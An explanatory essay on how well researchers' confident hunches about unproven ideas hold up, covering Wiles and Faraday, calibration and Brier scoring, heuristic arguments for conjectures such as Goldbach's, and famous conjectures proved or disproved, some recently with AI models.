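# How reliable are researchers' hunches about their own unproven ideas?

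## What counts as a hunch and how its reliability is measured

In research, a hunch is a belief that an idea is true or will work, held before anyone has proved it or tested it decisively. Researchers use hunches to choose much of their work because proofs and decisive tests come late and require a lot of resources. A hunch can be anything from a faint suspicion to a feeling of certainty.

In June 1993, Andrew Wiles gave three lectures in Cambridge, England, sketching a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem, which had gone unproved for more than 350 years, states that no nonzero whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Wiles had worked on it since 1986 and felt certain that his proof was complete. In *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem*, Wiles (1995) recounts that by the autumn he realized one construction in the argument was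 "incomplete and possibly flawed". He spent months trying to repair it, without success. On September 19, 1994, while taking a last look at the broken argument to find exactly why it failed, he saw that an approach he had set aside in 1991 could work instead.

In 1993, Andrew Wiles was right that Fermat's Last Theorem was true, but his proof contained an error. How often are researchers right when they are confident in their own unproven ideas? Anyone choosing among untested ideas needs some answer, whether they are planning their own next year of work or reading someone else's grant application. Alignment researchers, for example, face such choices in trying to make AI systems do what their developers intend and stay safe as they grow more capable.

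### Four claims inside one hunch

A researcher who feels sure of an idea may be sure that it is true, that this approach will prove it or make it work, that the work will be done by a certain date, or that the result matters. Any of these beliefs can be right while the others are wrong.

Wiles's history shows that a researcher can be wrong about how to prove a theorem even when the theorem is true. In 1986 he hoped, "rather naively" as he later put it, that techniques from Iwasawa theory would carry over to the problem and that the prime number 2 would be enough. Some months later he switched to 3. In August 1991 he learned of a construction by Matthias Flach, quickly became convinced that extending it was the more plausible route, and dropped what he had been doing. That route failed, but even after the gap in the proof appeared he went on believing it was the correct one, and he ignored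 a colleague, Henri Darmon, who encouraged him to reconsider the older argument. In 1994 he and Richard Taylor tried the prime 2 again and were stuck by the end of August. Faltings (1995), in *The Proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem by R. Taylor and A. Wiles*, wrote that the final paper by Taylor and Wiles "does not close this gap but circumvents it".

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 100 percent. No approach can prove a false statement, so a researcher's credence that an approach will succeed should never exceed their credence that the statement is true. Their credence that the approach will succeed by next summer should also be no higher than their credence that it will succeed at all. A researcher could sensibly be 95 percent confident that a theorem is true, 50 percent confident that a particular method will prove it, and 10 percent confident of a proof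 within the year. People who rely on a general feeling of being sure don't separate these credences, and they usually set the lower ones too high.

Predicted dates for finishing a proof can be too early or too late. According to the magazine Nautilus, the gap that the reviewer Nick Katz found in Wiles's argument seemed straightforward to repair at first. Stewart (1995) recalled in a public lecture at Gresham College that a year later, by the autumn of 1994, some experts expected at least three more years of hard work and others thought the gap might never be filled. Wiles announced the solution that October.

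David Hilbert, who published a famous list of open mathematical problems in 1900, was no better at judging difficulty. According to Scientific American, he expected the proof in his seventh problem to be very difficult, but Alexander Gelfond had it by 1934, while the sphere-packing question in the eighteenth looked straightforward but was not settled until the late 1990s. Hilbert supposedly also said that if he woke after a thousand years, he would first ask whether anyone had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude in November 2026, 126 years after Hilbert's list.

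The experts of 1994 were judging someone else's work, whereas Wiles was judging his own. The author of an idea knows things about it that outsiders cannot see, but also has more reason to want it to be true, so evidence about one kind of judgment may not apply to the other.

Believing that an idea would matter if true is different from believing that it is true, and the physicist Michael Faraday kept the two separate. He suspected that gravity and electricity were related, and that bodies might therefore develop electric currents as they fell toward the Earth and opposite currents as they rose. In *The Bakerian Lecture. Experimental Researches in Electricity. Twenty-Fourth Series*, Faraday (1851) conceded that any such effect would be exceedingly small, but wrote that if it was real, "no terms could exaggerate the value of the relation". He wound 350 feet of covered copper wire into a hollow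 coil, connected it to an instrument for detecting small currents, and dropped it 36 feet onto a cushion. The instrument showed no current. When he fixed a copper cylinder inside the coil, the needle gave slight but regular signs of a current as the coil fell, and of the reverse current as he raised it. He had hoped for this result, and it made him think a link with gravity more probable. He then traced the signal to a stretch of connecting wire that repeated falls had loosened into a loop, where the Earth's magnetism was producing the current. No later variation of the experiment gave an effect that survived his checks.

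Faraday ended the paper by writing that the negative results "do not shake my strong feeling" that a relation exists. *The Science & Religion of Michael Faraday*, from the SHiPS Resource Center, reports that he returned to the experiments in 1859 and that nobody has ever found such an effect. He may well have been right about how important the effect would have been. The importance of an unlikely idea can justify testing it, but doesn't make it more likely to be true.

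His closing sentence is also vague. The experiments tested whether falling bodies produce currents, but the feeling concerned "a relation" of some kind, which could still exist however many tests failed. Before anyone can check how reliable a hunch was, the person who had it has to say what would prove it wrong. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, did this by asking the leaders of medical trials for three probabilities about their own trial: that the main result would be statistically significant in favor of the treatment, that the trial would recruit its planned number of patients, and that it would close by the date on its registration.

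### Scoring a set of hunches

A single outcome is little evidence of whether a credence of 80 percent was reasonable, because that credence already allows for a one in five chance of failure. Judging credences means taking a set of them with known outcomes and looking for two qualities.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated researcher gives ideas an 80 percent chance of being true, about 80 percent of them are. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to ideas that turn out true than to ideas that turn out false, whatever the overall level of the probabilities. A common measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true idea was given a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5,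 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. If p is the forecast as a fraction and o is the outcome (1 if the idea succeeded, 0 if it failed), the score is the average of (p − o)² over all the forecasts. A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50 percent gives 0.25. Because the errors are squared, confident misses raise the score sharply. A forecast of 80 percent has a squared error of 0.04 when the idea succeeds and 0.64 when it fails.

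Suppose two researchers, Ana and Ben, each have ten ideas, and six of each person's ideas succeed. Ana gives every idea an 80 percent chance of success. Ben gives 90 percent to five ideas, all of which succeed, and 70 percent to the other five, of which one succeeds. Both average 80 percent but succeed 60 percent of the time, so both are overconfident by 20 points. The last two columns of the table show the scores someone would get by giving all ten ideas the same chance.

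| | Ana | Ben | Always 50% | Always 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average credence | 80% | 80% | 50% | 60% |
| Brier score | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Ana would have done better by saying 50 percent every time, which expresses no opinion. Ben did better than both constant forecasts because he gave his higher number to the right ideas.

Ben's individual numbers are less well calibrated than Ana's. His 70 percent ideas succeeded only 20 percent of the time, and the average squared gap between his stated probabilities and the actual success rates is 0.13, against 0.04 for Ana. But a colleague who knew his record could correct for this by reading his 90 as 100 and his 70 as 20, which would bring his Brier score down to 0.08. The best correction for Ana, reading every 80 as 60, gives a score of 0.24 and still doesn't help anyone choose among her ideas. Other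 people can fairly easily correct for overconfidence if they have a record of past forecasts, but they can't make up for a lack of discrimination.

The 60 percent in the last column is the base rate, meaning how often ideas of the same kind succeed. It is a tougher benchmark than 50 percent, since a forecaster who cannot beat it has added nothing to the historical average. In the example it comes from the ten ideas themselves, but in practice it has to come from other ideas, and someone must decide which ones count as the same kind. Benjamin and colleagues took their base rate for finishing on time from 7,327 registered trials, but a mathematician with a new approach to an old problem has no such register.

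Ana's record could also be bad luck, because ten ideas are very few. A perfectly calibrated researcher who gave each of ten unrelated ideas an 80 percent chance would still see six or fewer succeed about 12 percent of the time. Most researchers never build up enough settled hunches for a firm personal score, so studies pool people. In the survey by Benjamin and colleagues, each investigator gave one forecast per question, so the score describes the investigators as a group and can't show which of them are like Ben.

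### Three ways to be overconfident

*Overconfidence over the lifespan* (Prims and Moore, 2017) distinguishes three errors that psychologists call "overconfidence". Overestimation is thinking you are better than you are. Overplacement is wrongly thinking you are better than other people. Overprecision is being too sure that you know the truth. In the paper's example, a student is certain they scored below 60 percent on an exam and came last in the class, but they actually scored 75 percent, around the class average. The student underestimated both their score and their ranking, but was still overprecise because they were far too sure of a wrong answer.

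Overestimation is expecting eight of your ten ideas to work when only six will. Overplacement is believing your ideas have better prospects than your colleagues' when they don't. Overprecision is being too sure of your estimate, such as insisting that exactly eight will succeed. Prims and Moore point out that the usual method of asking for confidence one item at a time cannot fully separate overestimation from overprecision. Ana's 80 percent estimates might come from too high an opinion of her ideas or too much trust in her judgment of each one.

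Even a modest researcher may badly overestimate their own ideas. Prims and Moore explain that when performance is very poor, an estimate of it has more room to be too high than too low. If only one in twenty of a person's ideas will work, almost any honest but wrong estimate of that number will be too high. People know even less about others' performance than about their own, so they overrate others by more. On a hard task, the same person can therefore overestimate their own results and still believe they are worse than everyone else.

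### Which hunches survive to be counted

All these measures assume a fair sample of hunches. The historical record is far from fair because it has a selection effect, meaning that the cases we can see are not typical of all cases. Suppose a researcher feels sure of twenty ideas and five work out. She publishes the five and mentions one of the failures. A reader going by her papers would count five successes in six, or 83 percent, when the true figure is 25 percent.

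Faraday mentioned some of the missing cases in an earlier paper. *Experimental Researches in Electricity. Nineteenth Series* (Faraday, 1846), published five years before the gravity paper, reported that a magnet can rotate polarized light as it passes through heavy glass. Faraday had been convinced for years that light and the other forces of nature were connected. He stayed convinced through earlier failures, including many attempts "which were never published", and this time he was right. The same belief, held about as stubbornly, led him to the gravity experiments. If he had left those results unpublished too, his record would now make it look as if his convictions came true.

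Famous mathematical conjectures, which are precise statements thought to be probably true but not yet proved, are a selected group for a different reason. People mostly forget conjectures that are refuted within a week, and few remember that a theorem proved within a month was ever a conjecture. The conjectures with names are those that stayed unresolved for decades, so the share that turn out false will depend heavily on whose list one counts. Wiles's story is also selected, since he wrote it as the introduction to a proof that worked. Mathematicians who never closed the gaps in their proofs had much less reason to publish an account of how confident they had been along the way.

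The remedy is to record hunches before anyone knows how they will turn out. For this reason, Benjamin and colleagues sent their survey within about six and a half months of a trial's registration, but their results still leave out the investigators who chose not to answer.

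## Why mathematicians believe statements they cannot prove

Even a fair record of how often hunches come true would not explain why a belief without proof should do any better than guessing. Mathematicians have had to think about this because they firmly believe some statements that have resisted proof for centuries. One is Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as in 1984 = 1979 + 5. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Gowers (2023) writes that most mathematicians who have thought about the conjecture are extremely confident that it is true. He argues that they need such beliefs to do research, since anyone looking for a proof has to keep guessing which intermediate statements are true and when to give up on an approach.

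But a mathematical statement is already true or false, so it is unclear what a 90 percent chance of being true could mean. The logician Kurt Gödel thought such probabilities made sense. His example was the claim that, for every n, at least one digit between the nth and the n²th digit of π is not zero. He wrote that its probability gets closer to 1 as one checks more values of n. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) quotes the philosopher George Boolos, who skeptically wondered how far someone would have to check before the probability passed .999.

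### What "probably true" could mean

A coin that has landed under someone's hand is already heads or tails, but it still makes sense to give heads a 50 percent chance. Gowers extends this to arithmetic. He took the 201st through 205th digits of 2¹²⁰⁰, added them to 1,000,000, and asked whether the result was prime. This procedure isn't random, but about 7 percent of the whole numbers between 1,000,000 and 1,100,000 are prime, and he had no reason to think his number was unusual among them. So 7 percent was a sensible probability to give it until he checked. The number, 1,006,441, turned out to be prime.

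On this view, a credence about one statement is a success rate for a class of statements like it. MacFie reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of computation. The best answer for a single statement is its truth value, so methods of assigning probabilities can only be compared across a set of problems. The right class also depends on how much work someone has done. Barak, in *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique, or do algorithms believe in unicorns?*, treats these probabilities as the beliefs of an observer with limited computing time. Such an observer can work out that no large prime is divisible by 2, 3 or 5, but after ruling out small factors like these, has to treat the primes as a random set.

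Goldbach's conjecture does not belong to an obvious class in the way that 1,006,441 does. Gowers argues that a mathematician who calls it probably true is judging whether a certain kind of reason exists. He starts from the "no-coincidence principle" that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. Most mathematicians believe, for instance, that π is normal, meaning that every sequence of digits turns up as often as it would in a random string. If the digit 7 stopped appearing at some point, there would have to be a reason. People had calculated 62.8 trillion digits without finding any bias, and Gowers finds it very hard to imagine what could explain a bias that began later.

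He then widens "coincidence" to "miracle", to cover surprises that have no natural probability. For example, checking that two given primes multiply to a given large number is easy, but it would be a miracle if this alone guaranteed an easy way of finding them. Under this "no-miracle principle", an unproved statement is probably true if a miracle would have to happen for it to be false, because miracles in mathematics have explanations and, in mathematicians' experience, explanations of the kind needed here are rare.

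The argument works only for natural statements. Gowers invents a rival to Goldbach's conjecture, in which every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes except the powers of 2^1,000,000,000, which never are. Every check of the real conjecture so far fits the rival equally well, but nobody should believe the rival. It would be false if the pattern found so far continued, which would not take a miracle.

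### Pólya's rules

In 1954 the mathematician George Pólya set out rules for how belief in a conjecture should change with new evidence. When a consequence of the conjecture turns out to be true, the conjecture becomes much more credible if that consequence would have been very unlikely without it, but only a little more credible if the consequence was likely anyway. Pólya also held that a conjecture gains some credibility when someone proves a similar statement.

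Gowers explains the first two rules with Bayes's theorem, the standard formula for revising probabilities:

P(A given B) = P(A) / [P(A) + P(B given not A) × P(not A)]

Suppose a mathematician has a credence of 50 percent in A, and A implies B. If B would have had only a 1 percent chance of being true were A false, learning that B is true raises the credence in A to 99 percent. If B would have had a 90 percent chance anyway, the credence rises only to 53 percent. The likelihood ratio is how much more often a sign appears when an idea is true than when it is false, and it multiplies the odds. It is 100 in the first case and about 1.1 in the second.

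In a numerical example, Gowers places points on a circle, joins every pair with a straight line, and counts the regions inside. One to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. This doubling cannot continue forever, because a short argument shows that n points never give more than n⁴ regions, and repeated doubling would eventually exceed that. The simplest formula left is a polynomial of degree four, which gives 31 for six points. Gowers thought such a formula had about a 75 percent chance of being right, and that if it was wrong, the count would still be 31 by luck about one time in six. Six points do give 31 regions, which raises the credence in the formula to 18/19, or about 95 percent. The count for seven points, 57, also fits and raises it to about 99.5 percent.

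The formula is exact, but mathematicians have to supply its inputs. Gowers based his 75 percent on having seen a great many similar problems. A beginner might think it unlikely that two primes add up to 10,000,000, and so give far too much weight to a single successful check of Goldbach's conjecture.

### Goldbach's conjecture and random primes

By the time Gowers wrote, computers had confirmed Goldbach's conjecture for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because large primes are so plentiful that almost any large even number would be the sum of two of them even if the conjecture were false. Nearly all even numbers are also far larger than those checked, and some patterns in number theory hold for a very long time before they fail. According to Gowers, the philosopher Alan Baker concluded that such checks do not, and should not, raise mathematicians' confidence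 by much.

Counting the ways to write each even number as a sum of two primes is more informative than checking that at least one way exists. On average, the count grows as the even numbers get larger, so if small numbers are unrepresentative, they are probably the hardest cases for Goldbach's conjecture.

Stronger evidence comes from a heuristic argument, which makes a statement likely without proving it. The prime number theorem states that roughly one in log n whole numbers near n is prime, where log is the natural logarithm. In the crudest random model, each number is therefore prime with probability 1/log n, independently of the rest. This can't be quite right, because about half the model's primes would be even. A better model removes every number with a small prime factor and raises the probability for the rest to compensate.

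The better model predicts how many ways there should be to write an even number as the sum of two primes. Take a large even number n and a prime p other than 3. If n is a multiple of 3, then n − p never is, which makes n − p more likely to be prime. If n is not a multiple of 3, n − p is divisible by 3 for about half of all primes p, which rules those primes out. Multiples of 3 should therefore have about twice as many representations as other even numbers. Even among small numbers the difference is visible, as 96 is the sum of two primes in seven ways and 98 in only three. By the same reasoning, a factor of 5 should raise the count by a third and a factor of 7 by a fifth. Combining the effects of all the small factors gives a formula for the approximate number of ways, which Gowers says matches the tables remarkably well.

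By Pólya's first rule, this agreement is much stronger evidence than the checks up to 4 × 10¹⁸. An even number is likely to have at least one representation anyway, but counts that repeatedly come close to the prediction would be very surprising unless the primes behaved as the model assumes. The model also predicts other things, such as how many pairs of primes differ by 2, so it could have failed many separate tests. If the model is right, the chance that an even number has no representation shrinks so quickly as the numbers grow that the total chance across all the unchecked numbers is tiny. The computer checks help here because they cover the small numbers, where an accidental failure was most likely.

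Gowers argues that the random model can raise people's confidence in Goldbach's conjecture, even though the model more or less implies the conjecture and so can't be more likely to be true, because people may not have noticed the connection. Someone who was 80 percent sure of the conjecture and then learns that it follows from a broader claim they have reason to hold at 99 percent should become more confident in the conjecture.

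### Tao's list of evidence

In a 2010 comment on Lipton's *Guessing the Truth* (2010), a blog post about mathematicians' wrong guesses, the mathematician Terence Tao listed the main kinds of support for a conjecture. He did not rank them formally, but he commented on how strong most of them are. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest, based on those comments.

| Kind of support | Tao's view of it |
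|---|---|
| Nobody can find further examples, so the known list is probably complete | Thin by itself; has produced many false conjectures |
| Proofs of special cases | Usually weak if they cover only low dimensions; better if they cover, say, all odd dimensions and the even ones up to 8 |
| Computer checks that a false conjecture might also pass | Mild, even for ten trillion checks of the Riemann hypothesis |
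| Proofs of similar statements | Encouraging, particularly if they required new ideas |
| Attempts at disproof keep meeting the same kind of obstacle | A possible sign of hidden structure, but hard to make precise |
| Data that match a precise numerical prediction | Quite convincing |
| The conjecture follows from a bolder one that has survived many varied tests | Much more convincing than support for the narrow statement alone |

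Tao warns about the first row that a person who finds no more examples may simply have "a lack of imagination". Whoever made the conjecture is probably the most exposed to this, because they also searched for the exceptions. Gowers was in a similar position early in his career. He spent a long time trying to prove a theorem that would have settled a famous problem about Banach spaces, a kind of infinite-dimensional space, until someone else found a counterexample, a case in which the statement fails. He reused some of the ideas elsewhere.

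Tao also thought that debates about the exact strength of such evidence soon stop being useful because of ignorance and bias. He was more confident in mathematicians' ability to tell which of two conjectures on the same topic has better support (discrimination) than in their ability to judge how strong that support is (calibration).

### Where the reasoning fails

Two sensible guesses about the number e^(π√163) are wrong. Someone who has not calculated it has no reason to expect it to lie near a whole number, and would put the chance of its being within a million-millionth of one at almost zero. Its value is 262537412640768743.99999999999925..., which is that close. Someone who calculates twelve decimal places and sees only 9s would then guess that it is exactly a whole number, which it is not. Advanced number theory explains the near miss by showing that the number is the sum of a series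 whose first two terms are 640320³ and 744 and whose other terms are all tiny. Because the near miss has an explanation, it is consistent with the no-coincidence principle, but someone reasoning carefully from that principle would still have been wrong. Gowers nonetheless calls the first guess perfectly reasonable.

Other patterns hold for a long time and then break, as one of Pólya's own conjectures did. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that three positive fourth powers never add up to a fourth power. Noam Elkies disproved this in 1988, and the smallest counterexample is 95800⁴ + 217519⁴ + 414560⁴ = 422481⁴. A heuristic argument would have been a better guide than Euler's hunch. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) point out in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* that the simplest such argument predicts infinitely many solutions, spaced very far apart.

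The presumption of independence in Christiano and colleagues' title is the rule that if you know of no connection between two events, you multiply their probabilities. They apply it to Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. For a given a, there are a sums aⁿ + bⁿ with b no larger than a, and they all lie between aⁿ and 2aⁿ, a range of aⁿ whole numbers. The number of nth powers in that range is a fixed fraction of a. If the sums and the powers are unrelated, the expected number of matches is proportional to a × a / aⁿ, or 1/aⁿ⁻². Adding this up over every a gives an infinite total when n is 2 or 3 and a small total when n is larger. The estimated chance that any solution exists is 2.8 percent for n = 4, 0.14 percent for n = 5, and 0.005 percent for all higher exponents together. After checking a modest number of small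 cases, Christiano and colleagues put the chance of no solutions for any n above 3 at 99.99 percent. Paul Erdős and Stanislaw Ulam published essentially the same argument in 1971, more than twenty years before Wiles proved the theorem.

For n = 3, though, the same argument gives a 100 percent chance of a solution, and there is none. It predicts about three solutions among numbers up to a million, so the chance of finding none in that range would be about 5 percent. An algebraic identity, rather than bad luck, explains why there are none. It builds larger solutions out of smaller ones, and every large solution has to arise in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. A mathematician who learned this would have to lower the probability of a solution from 100 percent to 0.

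Christiano and colleagues conclude that these probabilities measure only the uncertainty due to chance, and leave out the possibility that someone will notice a connection that overturns the estimate. For example, the same method gives a probability of 1 that infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers are both prime, which is false because one number in each pair is even. A researcher's credence should include both kinds of uncertainty, but no one knows how to calculate the second.

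Random models can also mislead about extreme cases. An elliptic curve is a type of cubic equation, and its rank measures how complicated its set of fractional solutions is. By the 1970s most mathematicians believed that ranks have no upper limit, largely because people kept finding higher ones. Quanta Magazine's *Without a Proof, Mathematicians Wonder How Much Evidence Is Enough* describes a random model, posted in 2016, in which only finitely many curves have a rank above 21. An unrelated earlier model had given the same number, and the new one also matched limits already proved for special families of curves. Elkies, who had found a curve of rank 28, objected that the behavior of random curves may reveal little about the most extreme ones. Melanie Wood, who helped create the model, called herself agnostic.

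### Who decides what is natural

The no-miracle principle applies only to natural statements, and mathematicians judge naturalness with the same intuition that the principle is supposed to justify. Gowers suggests, as a partial test, that a statement is more natural the less it depends on arbitrary constants. For example, one statement about groups (sets whose elements can be combined and inverted) is that if x² is the identity for every x, then the order of combination never matters. This seems to depend on the number 2, but it can be restated as a claim about groups in which every element is its own inverse. The same statement with 5 in place of 2 has no such reformulation, and it is false.

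The test helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. Doubling was the most natural way to continue 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 until one knew more about circles. Gowers concedes that he has no definition of a "miracle" or a "nice formula" that would rule out every artificial example. He offers no justification for the principles and finds their success mysterious. His evidence for them is mathematicians' experience of finding explanations for apparent coincidences, and that experience may be biased by selection. If some striking statement were true for no reason, nobody could prove it, so it would never join the list of coincidences that turned out to have explanations.

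In *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, Barak (2012) also appeals to taste. He proposes imagining the simplest world in which the answer to an open question is yes and the simplest in which it is no, then betting on the nicer one. Applying this to two conjectures about which problems computers cannot solve efficiently, he guessed that Khot's Unique Games Conjecture was false and that Feige's hypothesis about random logic puzzles was true. If the Unique Games Conjecture were true, many problems would divide neatly into easy and hard ones, but a newer algorithm had blurred the division. Barak wrote that whether the blurred picture is less beautiful "is in the eyes of the beholder". He co-authored that algorithm, so he was partly judging his own line of work.

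### Attempts to write down the rules

If someone could state the rules of heuristic argument exactly, a computer could apply them and taste would matter less. Christiano and colleagues were looking for a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a statement and a set of arguments and returns a probability. They listed six properties it should have. It should give a constant its own value, add estimates consistently, respect proofs, ignore irrelevant arguments, give the same answer when arguments are repeated or reordered, and presume independence where no argument suggests a connection. They knew of no estimator with all six, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that few other people had tried to formalize such rules.

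Even an ideal estimator's guesses would sometimes become less accurate as it received more arguments. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, so the best first guess for their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 moves the guess to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the valid proof has moved the guess further from the truth. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can usually cause such errors on purpose, and a researcher who remembers mainly the arguments in favor of an idea could cause them by accident.

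*A computational no-coincidence principle*, a later proposal from the Alignment Research Center, tries to make Gowers's principle itself precise. It concerns reversible circuits, which scramble a string of bits so that each output comes from exactly one input. For a circuit on 3n bits, the outrageous coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. When n is 10, there are about a million such inputs, and in a random scramble each would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing an output ending in 10 zeros. The chance that none of them does is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴.

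The center conjectures that any circuit with this property has a structure that explains it. More exactly, there should be a fast checking program that accepts every such circuit when given a suitable short hint, but rejects 99 percent of random circuits whatever the hint. Changing 99 to 100 would turn this into a famous and much stronger claim, NP = coNP, which Gowers regards as extraordinary. Jacob Hilton explained that the center hopes to judge coincidences by the length of their descriptions rather than by taste. About 1,000 possibilities can be described in 10 bits. If each has a 1 percent chance of occurring, about ten should occur by luck and need no explanation. Gowers likewise finds it surprising that the first thousand digits of π include six 9s in a row, but not surprising enough to need an explanation.

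The evidence for the conjecture is still mostly heuristic. Neyman reports that in experiments with small circuits, the ones with the property had a very obvious structure. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, with one further assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself. The center suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. It acknowledges that its belief rests on an intuition similar to Gowers's, so the objection about taste still applies to the formal version.

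The center wants such rules to explain how neural networks behave, and it has since turned to a goal that is easier to test. *Competing with sampling* describes the goal of estimating a network's outputs from its internal structure at least as accurately as sampling, which means running the network on random inputs. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports success for one simple type, wide networks with random, untrained weights. The method gave more accurate estimates than sampling did, and it never ran the network.

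## Famous conjectures and experts' stated odds

Mathematicians have no complete rules for deciding what to believe without proof, so the best test of their judgment is whether the statements they believed were later proved or disproved. Famous conjectures are not representative enough to show how often mathematicians are wrong, but they show who believed what, how strongly, and which kinds of evidence misled them.

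### Conjectures that turned out false

Euler conjectured in 1769 that, for any k above 2, the sum of at least two but fewer than k positive kth powers is never a kth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found a counterexample by computer: 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Lipton included the conjecture in *Guessing the Truth*, a list of about a dozen guesses that were mostly wrong. Few of the people who made these guesses recorded how confident they were, so "believed" could mean anything from a suggestion to near certainty.

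Pólya himself made a conjecture that turned out to be false. In 1919 he proposed that among the whole numbers up to any limit above 1, at least half have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Albert Ingham gave mathematicians a reason to doubt this in 1942, when he showed that it would imply exact relations among the zeros of the Riemann zeta function that nobody had any reason to expect. Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that the conjecture was false, and the smallest counterexample later turned out to be 906,150,257.

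In a 1957 letter, Warren Hirsch made a conjecture about polytopes, which are shapes with flat faces in any number of dimensions. He guessed that on a polytope with n faces in d dimensions, a path of at most n − d edges connects any two corners. Francisco Santos found an exception in 2010, with 86 faces in 43 dimensions. Lipton wrote that people had believed the conjecture for a very long time. Gil Kalai, an expert on the problem, replied that many had believed it, many had not, and many had done both. Several natural extensions had already failed, including one Hirsch himself had proposed. The experts were probably less surprised than Lipton's list suggests.

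Two other entries come from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computers need to solve different problems. Most researchers thought that a program with a small, fixed amount of working memory could not tell whether most of its input bits were 1s, because it had nowhere to keep the count. David Barrington proved that it could. Lipton, who had worked hard to prove the opposite, admitted he had "definitely guessed wrong". Researchers also expected that a computer with very little memory and the ability to make lucky guesses could confirm that two points in a network are connected, but not that they are disconnected. Neil Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi proved that it could do both.

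Like Lipton's struggle with the lower bound, Christopher Zeeman's experience is evidence about a researcher's own hunch. He spent almost ten years trying to prove that certain knotted spheres in five dimensions cannot be untied. Then one day he tried to prove that they can be, and succeeded within hours.

The bunkbed conjecture, which Pieter Kasteleyn proposed in the 1980s, is false, though it seems almost too obvious to need a proof. It concerns a network of points and links with a copy placed above it, like the upper bunk of a bed, and vertical posts joining some of the points to their copies. According to the conjecture, if links are removed at random, a point on the lower bunk is at least as likely to stay connected to another lower point as to that point's copy upstairs. This is true of every network with fewer than nine points, but in 2024 Nikita Gladkov, Igor Pak and Aleksandr Zimin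 found a network of 7,222 points for which the upstairs connection is more likely. The difference in probability begins with thousands of zeros after the decimal point, which is too small for random simulation to detect in practice.

### The surprises of 2026

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős showed that a suitably rescaled grid gives slightly more. He conjectured that no arrangement gives many more, meaning that for any fixed δ above 0, the maximum is below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough. According to Smithsonian magazine, most mathematicians assumed for the next 80 years that he was right.

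In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a disproof by one of its models. The proof constructs arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n. Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014. Noga Alon, who had often heard Erdős mention the problem in lectures, called the answer surprising.

People believed the conjecture for two main reasons. Nobody had substantially improved on Erdős's grid since 1946, and Alon and others had proved that the conjecture holds, in a certain sense, for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane. But Alon and Bloom (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, note that the problem behaves rather differently for those distances than for the ordinary one. The lack of progress on the grid was also weak evidence, because the new construction depends on deep results about algebraic number fields that number theorists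 knew well but hardly anyone expected to matter for points in a plane.

In July 2026 Alpöge disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. It concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point of a space to another point. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volumes near each point. The conjecture states that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the first. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives Alpöge's counterexample in three dimensions:

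f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to the point (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. This can be checked by hand. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) explains the geometry behind the example and constructs many others. The two-dimensional case is still open. Support for the conjecture had come largely from special cases, such as a proof for all maps of degree two, and some specialists already doubted it in higher dimensions. Mathematicians had also announced many proofs over the decades, and any that covered three or more dimensions must have been wrong.

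Many researchers were too optimistic about how fast matrices can be multiplied. A matrix is a table of numbers, and the textbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. Since 1969, researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.37. Many expected the true value to be 2, the lowest possible, since the answer alone has n² entries. In November 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4. Someone following Barak's advice to bet on the nicer world would probably have chosen 2.

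OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, a longstanding claim about which groups one can recover from certain algebras built from them. It also mentions that Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues followed up the unit distance result by disproving the sum-product conjecture for real numbers, which states roughly that a finite set of numbers cannot have both few different sums and few different products. Closely related ideas undermined the unit distance and sum-product conjectures, so mathematicians' confidence in the two was not independent. Anyone scoring a set of hunches should be wary of counting such cases as separate trials.

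### Conjectures that held

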